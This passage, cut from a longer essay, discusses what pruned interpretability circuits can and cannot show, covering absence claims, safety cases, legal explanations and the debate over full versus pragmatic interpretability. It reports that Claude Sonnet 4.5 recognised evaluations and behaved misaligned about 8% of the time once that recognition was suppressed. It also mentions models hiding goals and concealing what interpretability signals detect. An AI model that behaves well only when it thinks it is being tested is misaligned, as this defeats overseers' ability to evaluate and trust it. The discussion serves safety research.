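Manual edits change what a circuit is evidence for. The researchers removed dozens of nodes and rescaled two activations by hand to turn the pruning algorithm's output into the seven-node drawing of the bracket circuit, so the drawing partly reflects their judgement about which nodes were redundant.

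### Claims of absence

A pruned circuit gives the least support to the claim that the model has no other route to the output. Pruning removes any node that isn't needed for the task, so it tends to find one route even when the model has several. Suppose a search always returns a one-route circuit when the model has one route, and does so 90% of the time when the model has two. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, finding a one-route circuit raises the probability that the model has only one route from 50% to about 53%.

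Removing the circuit from the full model gives better evidence. If performance collapses, the model has no route that can do the task on those prompts without the circuit's nodes. But a second route might share a node with the first, and then both would fail together. Also, if a route becomes active only after a particular phrase, no ablation can reveal it on prompts without that phrase.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 forum post defending full reverse engineering, argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter used to hope that good approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make such arguments difficult in practice.

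Inspecting more of the model doesn't easily solve this. In *charbel raphael and lucius discuss interpretability*, one participant argues that looking at random parts of a model can't rule out deception, and that the alternative of listing every type of feature ("enumerative safety") is very poorly specified.

Researchers can still report a failed search. Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup to their animacy circuits, and their result supports a claim such as "After removing the 20 highest-ranked edges, the same search found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.06 in any of the four models." This describes how thoroughly they searched without ruling out that a different search might find a backup.

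### Safety cases and legal documents

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many of its claims are about what a model lacks, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users. Gao and colleagues hope to use circuits in safety cases, and state that safety guarantees require a way to check that an explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

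Circuits are more useful for finding a danger than for ruling one out. If researchers find a deception circuit and confirm its role in the full model, they have good evidence that the model can deceive, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it can't. A circuit can also suggest inputs on which the full model might fail. Researchers can then test the full model on those inputs and base the safety case on the results, and on safeguards that would still work if the circuit-based explanation were wrong.

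Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doesn't expect researchers to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want, according to an excerpt in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, which Wiblin recorded in July 2025. But according to the interview's introduction, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would still miss about 19% of the concepts in use, and a claim that the model isn't using a particular concept would be wrong if that concept were among those missed.

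The EU's AI Act, as Mahale quotes it, requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither passage mentions circuits, but a provider could use a pruned circuit as supporting evidence for the general logic if the document also states the inputs and the ablation method.

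A task circuit is less suitable for explaining a decision about one person, because it describes what matters across many prompts. Li and Subramani found that most of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit did not belong to the circuit for the task. A factor's absence from a circuit also does not show that the model ignores it. If a lending model's circuit has no node that represents the applicant's postcode, the postcode could still affect decisions through many small contributions that pruning removed. Changing the postcode in real applications and recording the full model's decisions would test this much more directly.

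Mahale proposes a procedure for deciding when a circuit-based statement is fit to submit:

1. List every analysis that a competent analyst could defend.
2. Publish a fixed rule for turning circuits into statements.
3. Run the analyses and report what share of them lead to the most common statement.
4. Submit that statement only if its share exceeds a set threshold.

This would discourage providers from choosing a convenient circuit, but agreement between analyses doesn't make a statement true. In Mahale's own data, every circuit with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement, so a provider who listed only analyses that give large circuits would reach 100% agreement. Random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement, so the procedure should include a comparison with random circuits.

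### The case for partial explanations

A serious objection to these restrictions is that every scientific explanation omits detail. An engineer can predict the pressure in a tank without tracking each molecule. On this view, a partial circuit is a good explanation if it predicts the model's behavior or lets someone change it.

Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict two of the model's errors correctly, even though the circuit's description leaves out 59 nodes that survived pruning. Stray brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list as if it were nested, and the model closed very long nested lists as if they were flat, even when it was unpruned.

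The circuit may not explain the long-list result, since any small model might lose track of a long list. Similarly capable dense models also failed, which fits either explanation. But the errors varied with the strength of the channel that encodes nesting depth, and the stray brackets caused the specific error predicted from the circuit. Both findings favour the circuit explanation.

Partial circuits can also help researchers steer a model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model's string circuit, they changed one channel so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted. They translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change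 to a channel for predicting colons had a weaker effect.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of the mechanism, and their best method used a direction derived from a single pair of prompts.

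These are good reasons to value partial explanations, but whether an omission is harmless depends on how large its effect can be in the intended use. Suppose a circuit has a nesting signal of 2/*n* for a list of *n* tokens, and the model closes the list correctly as long as the signal is at least 0.08. The circuit then predicts errors on lists of more than 25 tokens. If parts missing from the circuit weaken the signal by a fifth, the full model fails on lists of more than 20 tokens. The circuit still correctly predicts that the model fails on long lists, but someone who used it to certify lists of up to 25 tokens would be wrong about those with 21 to 25.

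The requirement can be stated exactly. Let *m* be the full model's margin on an input and *m*_C the circuit's. If

|*m* − *m*_C| ≤ ε

for every input in the intended use, the circuit predicts the model's choice correctly whenever |*m*_C| > ε. A small average gap isn't enough. If the gap is 0.02 on 99 prompts and 8 on the hundredth, the average is only about 0.1, but the circuit may be completely wrong about the hundredth prompt.

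Researchers can rarely check every input, but if they find no gap above ε on 3,000 random prompts, they can be 95% confident that such gaps occur on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts from the same source. This may be good enough for a tool that suggests code, but not if people will search for inputs that make the model fail, because those inputs won't be a random sample.

The steering example has similar limits. It showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could misbehave when it was less aware of being tested, but not that 8% was the true rate, since the steering only partly suppressed that awareness. Google DeepMind also notes that it is hard to verify that changes in behaviour come from reduced awareness of testing and not from side effects of the intervention.

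### Full understanding or usefulness

Researchers disagree about the aims of the field, including how far to accept partial explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author worked on the weight-sparse models, argues for trying to understand networks completely. One reason is that very different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model may behave well only to hide its goals. Another reason is that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working on future models.

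The post describes real progress towards this goal. The 2022 indirect-object circuit needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while the weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, according to the post, every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise.

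Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse engineering and toward work that researchers can validate on today's models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team cites the persistent errors of sparse dictionaries, self-repair, and the cost of training models that are interpretable by design. It still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic and suggests that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand.

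Judging research by its usefulness also has drawbacks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on the ambitious post adds that optimising a model against an interpretability signal rewards hiding what the signal detects.

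The two sides disagree less about pruned circuits than these positions suggest. Google DeepMind lists handcrafted adversarial examples among its tests of understanding, and the ambitious side's bracket experiments are a good example of that test. Both sides can therefore accept a circuit that correctly predicts how the full model behaves on new inputs.

The pragmatic approach and full reverse engineering differ more over questions that no behavioural test can settle, such as whether a model that passes every test is concealing something. The pragmatic approach can sometimes expose concealment, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can't show that none remains. Full reverse engineering is meant to answer that question eventually, but a circuit would first have to pass the strict tests on which every current method scores zero.
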